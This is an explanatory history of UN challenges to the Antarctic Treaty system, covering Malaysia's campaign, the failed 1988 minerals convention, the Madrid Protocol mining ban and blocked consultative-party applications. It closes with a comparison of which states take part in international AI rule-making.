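Refusing to take part also left the resolutions formally unopposed. A reader who saw only that a text had passed by 96 votes to none might think the whole world agreed with it. The treaty states gave up the chance to vote on the wording, too. They might have lost, but with over thirty delegations on their side, they could have proposed amendments and made other governments vote on them. This might have produced milder resolutions, though the African states were unlikely to soften their demand on South Africa.

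Some governments that supported the treaty were uneasy about the confrontation. China's delegate regretted the loss of consensus and said that, until it returned, states should avoid confrontation and keep talking. Canada, which had not yet joined the treaty, abstained on all three drafts in 1985. Its delegate, Kirsch, complained that the committee was "creating a gap" between the treaty's members and everyone else. He blamed the drafts more than the treaty states' refusal to vote, though that refusal could not close the gap.

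In the First Committee's 1987 debate, one speaker said some developing countries believed that rich and technologically advanced states had taken for themselves the exclusive right to decide Antarctica's future. The speaker argued that an international consensus depended partly on making the treaty acceptable to these countries. The treaty states could keep control without that acceptance, but they could not expect the complaints to stop.

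Woolcott had warned in 1985 that the consultative parties might have to reconsider taking part in the discussions. They kept answering the Secretary-General's requests for their views, presumably so that his reports would not contain only their critics' side. Peter Beck, a historian at Kingston University, followed the debates each year in the journal *Polar Record*. In *Antarctica at the United Nations, 1985*, he found that year's arguments little different from those of earlier years.

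The Soviet delegate wanted Antarctica taken off the agenda in 1985, but the treaty states' refusal to vote did not remove it. *The United Nations and Antarctica 1993* (Beck, 1994) describes an eleventh annual discussion, which produced another resolution and left the UN's role in Antarctica as controversial as before.

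## The minerals convention and the mining ban

When the consultative parties began negotiating rules for Antarctic mining in 1982, nobody had found a deposit there worth mining. Seven years later, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, still did not expect an oil field or a metal mine for about three decades, if ever. According to its report *Polar Prospects*, only a world-class deposit would be profitable, and probably few of those remained to be found anywhere.

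The parties nevertheless spent six years on a convention and adopted it in Wellington on 2 June 1988. It never entered into force. Australia and France turned against it in 1989, and in 1991 the parties banned mining instead. Malaysia's complaint applied to both decisions, because the same small group made them for a continent that Malaysia thought belonged to everyone.

### Why the parties wanted rules before a discovery

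The Antarctic Treaty does not mention minerals. The consultative parties had discussed them since 1972 (Yoshida, *Adoption of the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*), and in 1981 they decided to negotiate an agreement. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention* (OTA, 1989) lists several reasons for the decision. Scientists had identified many minerals on the continent, though not in known commercial quantities. Oil companies were moving into Arctic waters and learning to work in ice. Some companies had shown interest in prospecting in Antarctica as early as 1969.

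OTA thought the main reason was political stability. If a company had found oil in the sector Australia claims, Australia would have expected to license the drilling and collect royalties, while the United States would have denied that Australia had the right to do either. Article IV of the treaty does not specify who may issue a drilling permit. Governments could agree on that more easily while none of them knew whose sector held the oil.

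OTA reports that the UN's growing interest in Antarctica spurred the parties to finish talks already under way, so Malaysia's campaign probably sped up the convention it opposed. Finishing before the treaty became open to review in 1991 would also have shown that the group could deal with new problems.

### How the convention would have worked

The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988) would have barred all mineral activity outside its rules. Before any activity began, the responsible body had to judge that it would cause no significant harm to air, water, wildlife or the climate. A company or government agency that wanted to operate needed a member state to sponsor it and was strictly liable for environmental damage. Nobody could apply to explore until the parties had agreed a separate protocol on liability.

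The 22 states that were consultative parties when the convention opened for signature in November 1988 would have had permanent seats on its main body, a commission, if they joined. Any other state that joined would have had a seat only while it was doing substantial research relevant to mining decisions or sponsoring exploration or extraction. A single commission member could have kept out a non-consultative party by objecting, but keeping out a new consultative party that qualified through research would have taken objections from more than a third of the members.

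The commission would have set general rules and decided which areas to open. For each open area, it would have appointed a regulatory committee of ten states to handle permits. Four seats would have gone to claimant states, including every member that claimed part of the area, and six to states without claims, including the United States and the Soviet Union. At least three of the ten would have had to be developing countries. If a state applying for a permit was not already on the committee, it would have joined while the committee considered its application.

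| Stage | What it allowed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting | Surveys, samples and drilling to 25 metres | No permit needed; the sponsoring state gave nine months' notice |
| Opening an area | Applications to explore for a named mineral | The commission, by consensus |
| Exploration | Deeper drilling and digging to assess a deposit | The regulatory committee, by two-thirds, with separate majorities of claimants and non-claimants |
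| Development | Commercial extraction | The regulatory committee, under the same voting rule |

Opening an area required consensus, meaning that no commission member formally objected, so any member could keep an area closed. Once the commission had opened an area, no single state could stop a project. If all ten members of a committee voted, two of the four claimants or three of the six other states could block a permit. The commission could ask a committee to reconsider a decision but could not overrule it.

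These rules make it hard to call the convention either a mining charter or an environmental treaty. OTA described it as neutral and expected any developer to face demanding hurdles. But the convention would have given companies a lawful route to mining in place of uncertainty.

According to OTA's chapter *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, the convention was the first Antarctic agreement to give claimants special rights because of their claims. Each claimant was guaranteed a seat on the committee for its own sector and could influence which other claimants joined it. In return, the claimants gave up any prospect of sole control over the minerals. This was a sensible bargain between governments that disagreed about ownership, but to a state that had never accepted the claims, it looked like a reward for making them.

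### What other states were offered

Only parties to the Antarctic Treaty could join the convention, and a newcomer would normally have had no seat on the commission. It could send delegates to a scientific advisory committee and to a special meeting of all members, but these bodies could only advise on whether to open an area. OTA thought the commission would find their advice hard to ignore, which was probably true of a clear environmental warning.

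The convention offered more to developing countries that joined. The commission had to create openings for joint ventures, and where companies competed for the same site, the rules had to favour the bid with the broadest participation, especially by developing countries. This might have helped Brazil or India, which could bring some money and expertise to a venture, but it offered much less to a poor country with neither.

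The convention did not guarantee states outside it any share of the proceeds. Operators would have paid levies and something like taxes or royalties, but each regulatory committee would have settled the terms case by case. The commission would have had to spend any surplus on promoting Antarctic research and wider participation in it, while respecting the interests of the states most directly concerned. Any commission member could have blocked a decision on how to spend it. This offered outside states far less than the loans and grants in Antigua's 1984 plan.

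The convention went further to meet complaints about secrecy by requiring public records of the commission's decisions and public reports from the scientific advisers. But prospectors could keep commercially valuable data to themselves for ten years, and longer if their government certified that the data still had value.

### Malaysia's objection and the parties' answer

Malaysia's delegate, Razali, attacked the convention in the First Committee on 21 November 1989. According to the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 44th Meeting* (1989), he asked how 25 countries could take for themselves the sole right to decide about Antarctica while 134 UN members had no part in it. He called the consultative parties "self-appointed guardians" and said some of them now seemed ready to become exploiters. He argued that the only fair arrangement was to manage Antarctica as the common heritage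 of mankind.

Razali also thought the parties contradicted themselves. They had said they urgently needed rules to prevent a scramble for minerals, but also that nobody had proved there were minerals worth having or could yet extract them. He asked why, then, they were acting with "unseemly haste".

The parties had a good answer to the charge of contradiction. If rules are easier to agree before a discovery, the absence of one is a reason to start negotiating. But that doesn't explain why they had to finish so quickly, or without the other 134 states. On OTA's estimate, they had decades to seek a wider agreement. They might reasonably have feared that including every state would make agreement impossible, since the Law of the Sea Convention had taken nine years to negotiate and the United States had refused to sign it because of its seabed mining rules. However, this practical concern doesn't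 answer Razali's question about whether they had the right to decide.

His case was weaker when he cited experts who thought the parties had exceeded their powers under the treaty. Nothing stops a group of states from making a new agreement among themselves on a subject an older one omits. The omission does more to weaken the group's claim to act for everyone. The founders could say that the world had lived with their rules on peace and science for decades, but in 1988 they had no such record on mining.

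In practice the convention would have constrained outsiders much as the treaty did, and OTA expected any attempt to mine outside the convention's rules would probably fail.

### How Australia and France ended the convention

Twenty consultative parties and 13 other treaty members had adopted the text in Wellington, but it could take effect only if 16 of the 20 consultative parties ratified it. Those 16 had to include every state needed for a regulatory committee in any part of Antarctica. All seven claimants therefore had to ratify, so any one of them could block the convention.

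Some Australian ministers had doubts from the start. Paul Keating, the treasurer, wrote to colleagues about the convention within days of its adoption, and in November 1988 a newspaper reported that he was warning against signing it. The foreign ministry wanted Australia to sign. In April 1989 the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, called for new negotiations, so Australia would not be alone if it refused. At the end of that month the Australian opposition leader, John Howard, also came out against mining.

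On 22 May the Australian cabinet decided not to sign the minerals convention and to seek a permanent ban on mining. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* reports that Prime Minister Bob Hawke went against his officials' advice. In August he and Rocard jointly declared that mining was incompatible with protecting the Antarctic environment.

Other consultative parties were angry that Australia had gone back on a text it had helped negotiate. New Zealand, Britain and the United States continued to defend the convention, and the British government took a bill to implement it through Parliament that July. But India had supported the Australian plan in June. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade lists 19 signatories to the convention, including China, Czechoslovakia and Japan, which signed after Australia had refused. It gives no ratification date for any of them.

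### The ban and the 2048 myth

The convention's supporters gradually gave way. New Zealand dropped its plan to ratify in early 1990, and later that year the US Congress passed a law banning Americans from mining in Antarctica. The consultative parties signed the Madrid Protocol on 4 October 1991, and it came into force on 14 January 1998. The protocol makes Antarctica a "natural reserve, devoted to peace and science" and requires an environmental assessment before any activity there.

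The ban is a single sentence, Article 7, which prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". It covers prospecting, which the 1988 convention would have allowed without a permit.

People often say that the ban expires in 2048, but the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that it has no time limit. The mistake comes from a provision on reviewing the Protocol. Until 2048, fifty years after it came into force, changing the ban takes the agreement of all the consultative parties. After that date any one of them can call a review conference, where the voting rules are somewhat easier. Under Article 25 of the Protocol, lifting the ban would then require several things:

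- A majority of all the Protocol's parties must vote for the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991.
- Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify it, including every one of those 26.
- A binding set of rules on mining must already be in force, with an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and with protection for the positions of claimants and non-claimants.

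Any of the 26 could therefore still stop a change from taking effect. Governments that wanted to lift the ban would also need an agreement like the one that failed in 1989.

The United States obtained a withdrawal clause before it agreed to sign the Protocol. If a review conference adopts a change and the change has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. A state that wants to mine cannot use this clause unless 20 of the 26 first vote for a change. But a large group that favoured mining could escape the ban even if a few governments refused to agree.

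The treaty states have tried to correct the mistaken belief that the mining ban expires in 2048. In a 2016 resolution, described in the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, they confirmed that the Protocol does not expire then. In Helsinki in 2023 they reaffirmed that the ban does not expire in 2048 "or any other year", and three-quarters of the consultative parties co-sponsored the text, according to a US embassy statement quoted by the Daily Maverick (2024). The Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* rightly notes that officials who celebrate the ban tend to leave out that governments can ask to review it from 2048. Such declarations are not binding, and the ban will last only as long as enough governments want it.

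### What changed the parties' minds

Two oil spills in 1989 are the most familiar explanation. In January the *Bahia Paraiso*, an Argentine supply ship, ran aground near an American station on the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked fuel. On 24 March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska. Razali told the First Committee that Exxon had reportedly spent 1.3 billion dollars and deployed 1,400 boats, 85 aircraft and more than 11,000 people on the cleanup, although the accident happened in spring and within reach of help. Nobody could have mounted such an effort in Antarctica.

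The spills made the convention much harder to defend, but opposition in Australia came before them, since Keating had objected the previous year. The spills probably mattered more in France, where Rocard spoke out four weeks after the Alaskan accident and the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau was campaigning for a ban.

Greenpeace and an international coalition of Antarctic campaigners were already circulating criticisms of the convention in the autumn of 1988, before either ship ran aground. They proposed a "world park" in which nobody would mine, which gave politicians an alternative to support. In Australia, where an election was due within about a year, both major parties wanted the votes of people who cared about the environment. Once Howard opposed mining, Hawke had little to gain at home by signing the convention.

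Australia may also have had an economic motive, which *Australia and the Convention for the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (Blay and Tsamenyi, 1990) examines alongside the environmental ones. Australia claims about two-fifths of the continent, and the convention would have ended any hope of keeping the minerals there for itself. A ban stopped everyone from mining them and left Australia's claim as it was, so ministers could support it to protect either sovereignty or the environment.

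These causes were enough to defeat the convention only because it could not enter into force unless both Australia and France ratified it. They were two governments out of 20, and most of the others still favoured the convention in mid-1989.

### Malaysia's share and its view of the result

There is little evidence that pressure at the UN changed the Australian or French position. The parties had ignored the Assembly's 1987 call to halt the minerals talks. Accounts based on Australian government files attribute the reversal to arguments between ministers, French doubts, environmental campaigns and the shipping accidents. Richard Woolcott, who had defended the treaty against Malaysia in New York, was head of Australia's foreign ministry by June 1989, when he went with Hawke to Paris. The Australian government therefore knew Malaysia's case well, but that doesn't show that the case persuaded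 it.

Members of the treaty group seem to have influenced Malaysia more clearly than Malaysia influenced them. In 1983 Malaysia had talked about billions of barrels of oil and how to share the benefits. By November 1989 Razali was mainly talking about ice, climate and a fragile wilderness. Malaysia had found that members of the treaty group were making a better case against mining than its own, and Razali quoted Hawke, Rocard and Cousteau, as well as an Australian minister who had called the convention "a starter's gun for miners".

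Malaysia may have had some indirect influence on the mining ban. The yearly UN debate gave campaigners an audience, and Greenpeace addressed an appeal to the UN in November 1988. Six years of accusations that the treaty states were dividing up the continent's wealth may also have made a ban more attractive to governments that wanted to look disinterested. This influence is plausible but much harder to document than Malaysia's part in speeding up the convention.

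Before the parties agreed on a mining ban, the critics had said how they would judge one. Indonesia's delegate, Poernomo, praised those who were abandoning the minerals convention, but said that protecting Antarctica should be a global responsibility, not just the signatories'. In December 1989 the Assembly urged all states to support a mining ban and said that the whole international community must take a full part in negotiating any new regime for the continent.

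The Madrid Protocol met only the demand about mining. The consultative parties negotiated it within the treaty system and kept the votes on implementing and amending it. Two months after signing it, they again refused to take part in the Assembly's vote on Antarctica. In 1984 Malaysia's delegate Zain had objected to self-appointed trustees with a material interest in the property. The ban removed much of that interest, at least while it lasts, but left the trustees self-appointed.

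## How the treaty states widened their group and how the campaign ended

The consultative parties refused to answer to the General Assembly, but they let more states vote. In the 22 years after the treaty came into force, they had admitted only Poland and West Germany. Between September 1983 and November 1990 they admitted thirteen more, according to *Operation of the Antarctic Treaty System*, a chapter of the treaty's official handbook.

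| Date of vote | State | Time since joining the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 1983 | India | 24 days |
| 12 September 1983 | Brazil | 8 years |
| 7 October 1985 | China | 2 years |
| 7 October 1985 | Uruguay | 6 years |
| 5 October 1987 | East Germany | 13 years |
| 5 October 1987 | Italy | 7 years |
| September 1988 | Spain | 6 years |
| September 1988 | Sweden | 4 years |
| 9 October 1989 | Finland | 5 years |
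| 9 October 1989 | Peru | 9 years |
| 9 October 1989 | South Korea | 3 years |
| 19 November 1990 | Ecuador | 3 years |
| 19 November 1990 | Netherlands | 24 years |

Only Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic have gained a vote since. East Germany's vote ended when Germany reunited in 1990, which leaves 29 voting members today.

India and Brazil got their votes in September 1983, nine days before the General Committee took up Malaysia's item and eleven weeks before the First Committee debated it. Neither had a station, but the parties noted that both had "firm plans" to build one in the coming season and counted these plans in their favour. This was within the rules, because Article IX gives an expedition as one way to qualify. But of the next nine states to gain a vote, eight already had a station and Peru was building one. In October 1989 the parties made Ecuador and the Netherlands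 wait another thirteen months because not everyone agreed that their research was substantial enough. The parties seem to have been unusually generous to India and Brazil, and the coming UN debate is the obvious reason.

A new voting member could block future rules, but the parties urged each applicant to accept the existing ones, which earlier meetings had adopted and all the voting members had approved. India declared that it would abide by these rules, which others had written over two decades.

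Six of the thirteen were developing countries, including China and India, the world's two most populous countries, so the treaty states could now say they represented much of mankind. But none of the thirteen was African. *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process* (Shibata, 2024) lists South Africa as the only African member of the treaty, with or without a vote, in August 2024.

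### Why India joined

India's Antarctic programme began before Malaysia's campaign. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, set up a Department of Ocean Development and some months later, in December 1981, launched the first Indian expedition, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Dakshin Gangotri, 1983*. Mahathir spoke to the General Assembly about nine months after that launch. A second expedition followed in the southern summer of 1982–83. Together the two expeditions studied subjects including the weather, glaciers, rocks, radio waves and the earth's magnetism. India was still outside the treaty and did not need anyone's permission to send them.

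It then built the station it had promised, Dakshin Gangotri, and used it until 1988–89, when the ice buried it.

*Polar Record*'s *India in Antarctica* (1991) explains that India began as a strong critic of the treaty system but recognised that full membership would serve it better. Membership was especially useful in 1983 because only consultative parties took part in the mining talks. India had a seat when the next session opened in Washington in January 1984. Had it stayed outside with Malaysia, it could have voted for resolutions on Antarctic minerals, but the treaty states were free to ignore such resolutions. As a voting member, it could argue over each article and withhold its consent, which gave it leverage it had lacked in the 1950s.

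In 1958 India had defended the principle that Antarctica concerned the whole international community. That principle was no weaker in 1983, but India's position had changed because it could now afford ships and a station. It kept some of its old views. In 1985 it voted to exclude South Africa from treaty meetings, but refused to vote on Malaysia's request for a larger UN study.

India has since become an established member of the treaty. It has two working stations, passed its own Antarctic law in 2022, and hosted the annual treaty meeting in 2007 and 2024 (Dash 2025, *The Antarctic Programme*).

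### Observers, documents and a secretariat

The treaty's non-voting members first attended a regular consultative meeting in Canberra in September 1983, the same month Malaysia's item went onto the UN agenda. The meeting agreed that the host government should send them the meeting's papers and send the final report to the UN Secretary-General. A delegation could now make its information papers public after the meeting if it had said it would do so when submitting them and no consultative party objected.

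The parties extended these cautious steps over the next fifteen years. In 1985 they agreed that their reports should describe the general trend of each discussion, and that every government should name an office to answer requests for information. In 1987 they reversed the rule on information papers, so that from the 1989 meeting a paper would become public unless its author had asked to keep it private. By 1998 they were encouraging each host to put all the official documents online once its meeting closed, unless a delegation objected.

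The 1983 decision had still not taken formal effect in 2001, when the parties noted that no recommendation made since 1981 had received all the approvals it needed. The handbook's table of approvals shows that the Canberra recommendations lacked only the approval of India, one of the old critics. This was probably neglect by officials in Delhi, and it made little practical difference because the parties were sending out their reports anyway.

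From 1983 the parties also decided before each meeting which international organisations to invite as experts. UN agencies such as the International Maritime Organization began to take part, as did the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, by the early 1990s. This gave Malaysia less than it wanted, because the experts advised the voting members, whereas the Assembly had asked in 1987 for a UN representative who would report back on those members.

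The treaty had no permanent secretariat until 2004. Before then, each meeting's host did the paperwork and paid for it. Norway, the host in 1998, complained about the cost and the lack of a central archive. Some delegates worried that the treaty's members might split into those that could afford to host and those that could not.

The parties agreed in 1992 that they needed a secretariat. Argentina offered Buenos Aires and the United States offered Washington. Most parties soon favoured Buenos Aires, but Britain, which still disputed both the Falklands and part of Antarctica with Argentina, did not accept it until 2001. The office, with a planned staff of at most nine, opened in September 2004. The territorial dispute caused the delay, which had little to do with critics at the UN.

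Outsiders can now read far more about the treaty meetings than they could in 1983, when Antigua's delegate attacked them for being closed, but journalists still cannot attend. Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) criticises this and gives krill as an example. At the 2025 meeting, several parties expressed concern about the region's highest krill catch in decades, which followed the lapse of a conservation measure whose renewal China and Russia had blocked. The public learned of this discussion from minutes released later. In 2026 the parties again agreed no new rules on opening their meetings, according to the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*.

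### The last UN debates

By 1994 the mining ban and the end of apartheid had removed the two subjects that had most divided the General Assembly over Antarctica. That December the Assembly adopted its resolution on Antarctica without a vote, and it did so again in 1996, 1999, 2002 and 2005. In these resolutions it mostly welcomed the information the treaty states were sending to the UN and encouraged them to send more. The treaty states could accept that easily because they were already sending information.

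The 2005 resolution was the last substantive one. It set no date for another debate, and the Assembly decided to "remain seized of the matter", a diplomatic phrase that keeps a subject open without requiring any action.

Malaysia had not formally abandoned its argument. In 2005 its delegate, Hamidon, still called Antarctica the common heritage of mankind. *If you can't beat 'em, join 'em* (Chiang, Ferrar and colleagues, 2012), a student report on Malaysia's accession, suggests that this left Malaysia able to raise a new challenge. That is a fair reading of the speech, but by then Malaysia was doing research in Antarctica with the help of the states it had challenged.

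### How Malaysia came to join

In 1996 New Zealand, whose delegates had been among the treaty's most active defenders at the United Nations, offered Malaysian scientists the use of its Scott Base. The Malaysian cabinet approved their participation in November 1997, and fieldwork began in 1999. Chiang and colleagues report that Malaysia had carried out about sixty projects with various countries by early 2012.

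Mahathir visited the Antarctic Peninsula in the southern summer of 2001–02. In 2002 the treaty's members decided to invite Malaysia to observe their meeting. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Malaysia attends Treaty meeting* attributes the invitation to Malaysia's growing interest in research and the possibility that it would join the treaty.

Malaysia took another nine years to accede. Asian Scientist's *Malaysia To Accede To 1959 Antarctic Treaty & Madrid Protocol* (2011) reported the cabinet's decision that August, and Malaysia completed its accession on 31 October. *Malaysia attends its inaugural ATCM meeting in Australia* (2012), an announcement by the science ministry, MOSTI, reported that the country's first delegation as a member, at Hobart in June 2012, had three people and a leader from the ministry. In the 1980s, Malaysia's diplomats had handled the subject.

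The accession changed Malaysia's rights less than people at home may have thought. As a non-consultative party, Malaysia could attend meetings and speak but had no part in the decisions, although The Star's *Malaysia accedes to Antarctic Treaty Pact* (2011) reported that it could now take part in decision-making. Asian Scientist presented independent expeditions as another benefit, but Malaysia had already been legally free to send them. Malaysia had taken on the treaty's duties on the terms its delegate had called "accession without representation" in 1983, and it still has no vote.

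Malaysian accounts of this policy change stress success. The Malaysian scholar Hamzah, whom Chiang and colleagues cite, argued that the mining ban gave the government a good way out of its UN campaign and showed that the campaign was working. He added that the new secretariat and the presence of UN agencies at treaty meetings were also in line with what Malaysia had asked for. This is generous to Malaysia, since there is little evidence that the UN debates caused the mining ban. But Hamzah may well be right about how the ban looked in Kuala Lumpur, because a government can drop a campaign more comfortably if it can say that it has won something.

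Tepper and Haward (2005), in *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica*, put more weight on domestic politics. Mahathir's Vision 2020 programme, which aimed to make Malaysia a developed country by 2020, increased Malaysian scientists' interest in Antarctica. Malaysia wanted to be known for its science, which gave it a new reason to work with the treaty states. It may also have had a commercial reason. Chiang and colleagues mention patents on Antarctic discoveries and see a continuing interest in the region's resources.

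Mahathir's retirement in late 2003 is another possible explanation, but most of the change happened while he was still in office, including the cabinet's approval of research, the first fieldwork and his own trip. The historian Peter Beck was tempted to think the retirement had allowed a major change of course at the UN, because Mahathir had pushed the issue so personally. Mahathir's departure may have made it easier for his successors to sign the treaty, though they waited eight years.

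### Did the critics change the treaty group?

One common view is that the group simply absorbed its critics, and another is that the critics forced it to reform. The group might also have changed in much the same way without them. The order of events helps to judge between these explanations.

| Date | Malaysia and the UN | The treaty states and applicants |
|---|---|---|
| December 1981 | | India's first expedition |
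| June 1982 | | Mining talks begin |
| September 1982 | Mahathir's speech | |
| March 1983 | New Delhi summit asks for a UN study | |
| August 1983 | Malaysia and Antigua request an agenda item | India joins the treaty |
| September 1983 | The Assembly accepts the item | Votes for India and Brazil; first observers; first rules on releasing papers |
| 1985–1989 | The Assembly votes against the treaty states' wishes | Nine more states gain votes; papers public by default |
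| October 1991 | | Parties sign the mining ban |
| December 1994 | Resolution agreed without a vote | |
| 1996–1997 | | New Zealand offers its base; Malaysia accepts |
| 2001–2004 | | Agreement on a secretariat, which then opens |
| 2005 | Last substantive resolution | |
| 2011 | | Malaysia joins the treaty |

China and Peru fit the idea of absorption well. Both had sided with the critics on some points before they became voting members of the treaty, and by 1990 neither took part in the Assembly's vote on Antarctica. But Romania moved in the same direction without ever becoming a voting member, so voting membership was not the only thing that led critics to change their position.

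What happened to Malaysia's early allies fits the absorption explanation less well. Eight states sponsored the 1983 resolution that asked for a UN study. On Shibata's list of August 2024, only two of them, Malaysia and Pakistan, belonged to the treaty, and neither had a vote. Antigua and Barbuda, which had requested the agenda item with Malaysia, still had not joined. The treaty group took in the critics that could pay for research and wanted to do it, while most of the others seem to have just stopped complaining.

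Malaysia had been agreeing on resolutions with the treaty states since 1994, two years before New Zealand's offer, so the offer did not end the UN campaign either. The invitation to Scott Base is better evidence of why Malaysia did not return to its old position after softening it.

The critics can most plausibly claim credit for the treaty states' greater openness. The consultative parties had met behind closed doors since 1961, and they adopted their first substantial rules on releasing papers in the same fortnight that Malaysia got its item onto the UN agenda. Delegates in Canberra had a note about the UN discussion, so the campaign very likely had some influence on the rules.

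It is much harder to credit the UN campaign with the new votes. India and Brazil were preparing for Antarctica before the Assembly debated it. East Germany had run a research base there since 1976, and Italy and Uruguay had joined the treaty before Mahathir's speech. The mining talks gave all of them good reason to want a vote soon, since voting members would write the rules and, under the 1988 convention, hold the permanent seats. Thirteen states gained votes between the start of those talks and the mining ban, and only three have done so since. This suggests that interest in minerals drove much of the expansion, but the UN campaign peaked in the same years, so the dates alone cannot separate the two causes.

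Most of these states would probably have gained votes eventually. Malaysia's campaign probably led the parties to admit some of them, especially India, sooner, because each new developing country made it harder to call the treaty a rich states' club. The parties kept control despite these concessions, because a new voting member needed the consent of all the old ones and an observer had no vote.

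### Applications blocked since 2019

No state has gained a vote since the Czech Republic in 2014, though several have tried. The parties have disagreed partly over what granting a vote means. When Poland applied in 1977, Britain wanted to treat the decision as admission to the group, while the United States thought the parties should only acknowledge that an applicant had met the research test. The parties adopted the American view, but also decided that they must all agree before acknowledging that an applicant has met the test. Shibata, a professor of international law at Kobe University, argues that a state that does the research therefore has a legal right to a vote. In practice, it can exercise that right only if none of the parties objects.

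Belarus applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Daily Maverick reports that Ukraine has blocked Belarus and that China and Russia have blocked Canada. The official report of the 2024 meeting in Kochi explained the refusals in wording that all the voting members had to accept. Some parties thought that Canada had shown commitment to science but had reported too few activities of its own in Antarctica. Others doubted the quality and range of Belarusian research. The report also recorded that many parties thought agreement on Belarus was impossible "under current political circumstances", meaning the war that Russia, with Belarus's support, is waging against Ukraine.

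Ferrada notes that this was the first time the official record had shown such a reason. Ukraine and some European governments tried to justify it legally under Article X and the preamble's reference to the UN Charter, which bans aggression. Shibata finds this reasoning "extremely tenuous", and he seems right, because Article X concerns what people do in Antarctica and nobody had accused Belarus of threatening peace there. He also fears that parties could use the same argument against any future applicant they accuse of violating human rights or another principle of the Charter.

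The rule is uneven. Russia, which started the war, keeps its vote because it is an original member, while Belarus cannot get one partly because it helped Russia. In the 1980s the parties would not remove South Africa for its conduct elsewhere. There is still a reasonable case for refusing Belarus, since Ukraine can hardly be expected to welcome as an equal a state that helps attack it. Shibata would limit the political objection to cases where an applicant actively helps one voting member attack another.

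Canada's problem is different. It has no Antarctic station, and Russia and China may sincerely doubt that its research is substantial enough. But its application is also tied to Belarus's, which neither country can change by sending more scientists. Ferrada found that opposition to one application made opposition to the other more likely.

The parties again failed to agree on either application in Milan in 2025, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Host Country Communique* (2025). In Hiroshima in May 2026 they considered Türkiye as well. Japan, the host, asked them to judge each country separately, and the Japanese Foreign Ministry reported that they did so but reached no consensus on any of the three. Türkiye had strong support, and the Lowy Institute thought it came close in private negotiations. The public accounts do not name the state or states that held out. Colombia had also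 applied, but a procedural problem with the agenda delayed its case until 2027.

War and rivalry also affected the rest of the Hiroshima meeting. The Strategist reports that the Ukrainian delegation demanded that Russia release a Ukrainian scientist it was holding on charges that Ukraine called false.

In 1983 Malaysia's main complaint about the voting rules was that most countries could not afford the research they required. Canada can afford it, and building a station would answer Russia's stated objection to giving Canada a vote. But Russia could then raise another objection, and no outside body could overrule it. Malaysia would face the same risk if it ever sought a vote, because all 29 governments that now have one would have to consent.

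## Which states make AI rules and which are left out

Governments have formed several overlapping groups on AI, most of which write voluntary standards or only hold talks. No treaty on AI has a fixed list of voting members.

| Arrangement | Began | Members | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | May 2023 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU | Voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers |
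| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | November 2024, under an earlier name | At its launch: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States | Shared methods for testing AI systems |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Forty experts on the panel; the Dialogue is open to all UN members | Reports and discussion |
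| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 founding signatories, including China, Russia and Brazil | Cooperation and training, so far mostly planned |
| US–China dialogue | September 2026 | The United States and China | Talks and a planned channel for AI incidents |

### The G7 and its partners

In October 2023 the G7 published a code of conduct for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. The G7 asks these companies to look for serious risks before and after release, and to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, on how they follow the code.

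About fifty governments have joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process. They can endorse the principles and attend meetings about them, but the G7 governments wrote the text.

The network in the second row began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brought together the government bodies that test AI models. Its members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025. Kenya was the only African founder, and China, India and all of Latin America were absent. The network cannot make binding rules, but if its members agree on how to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, companies will have good reason to use that test everywhere, and other countries will probably rely on the results.

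The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries it started in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs to AI. It chose partners largely for what they contribute to that supply chain. India joined in February 2026.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The two men also lead the trade talks, so either side could easily use AI safety as a bargaining chip over tariffs.

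Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and continue the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the next meeting by November. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese foreign ministry continued to use "AI".

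The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why a channel between the two governments might help. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. But the investor Stephen Wu pointed out that much depends on whether the two sides define an "incident" and on who staffs each end of the channel.

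Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so the public evidence for it is Bessent's word.

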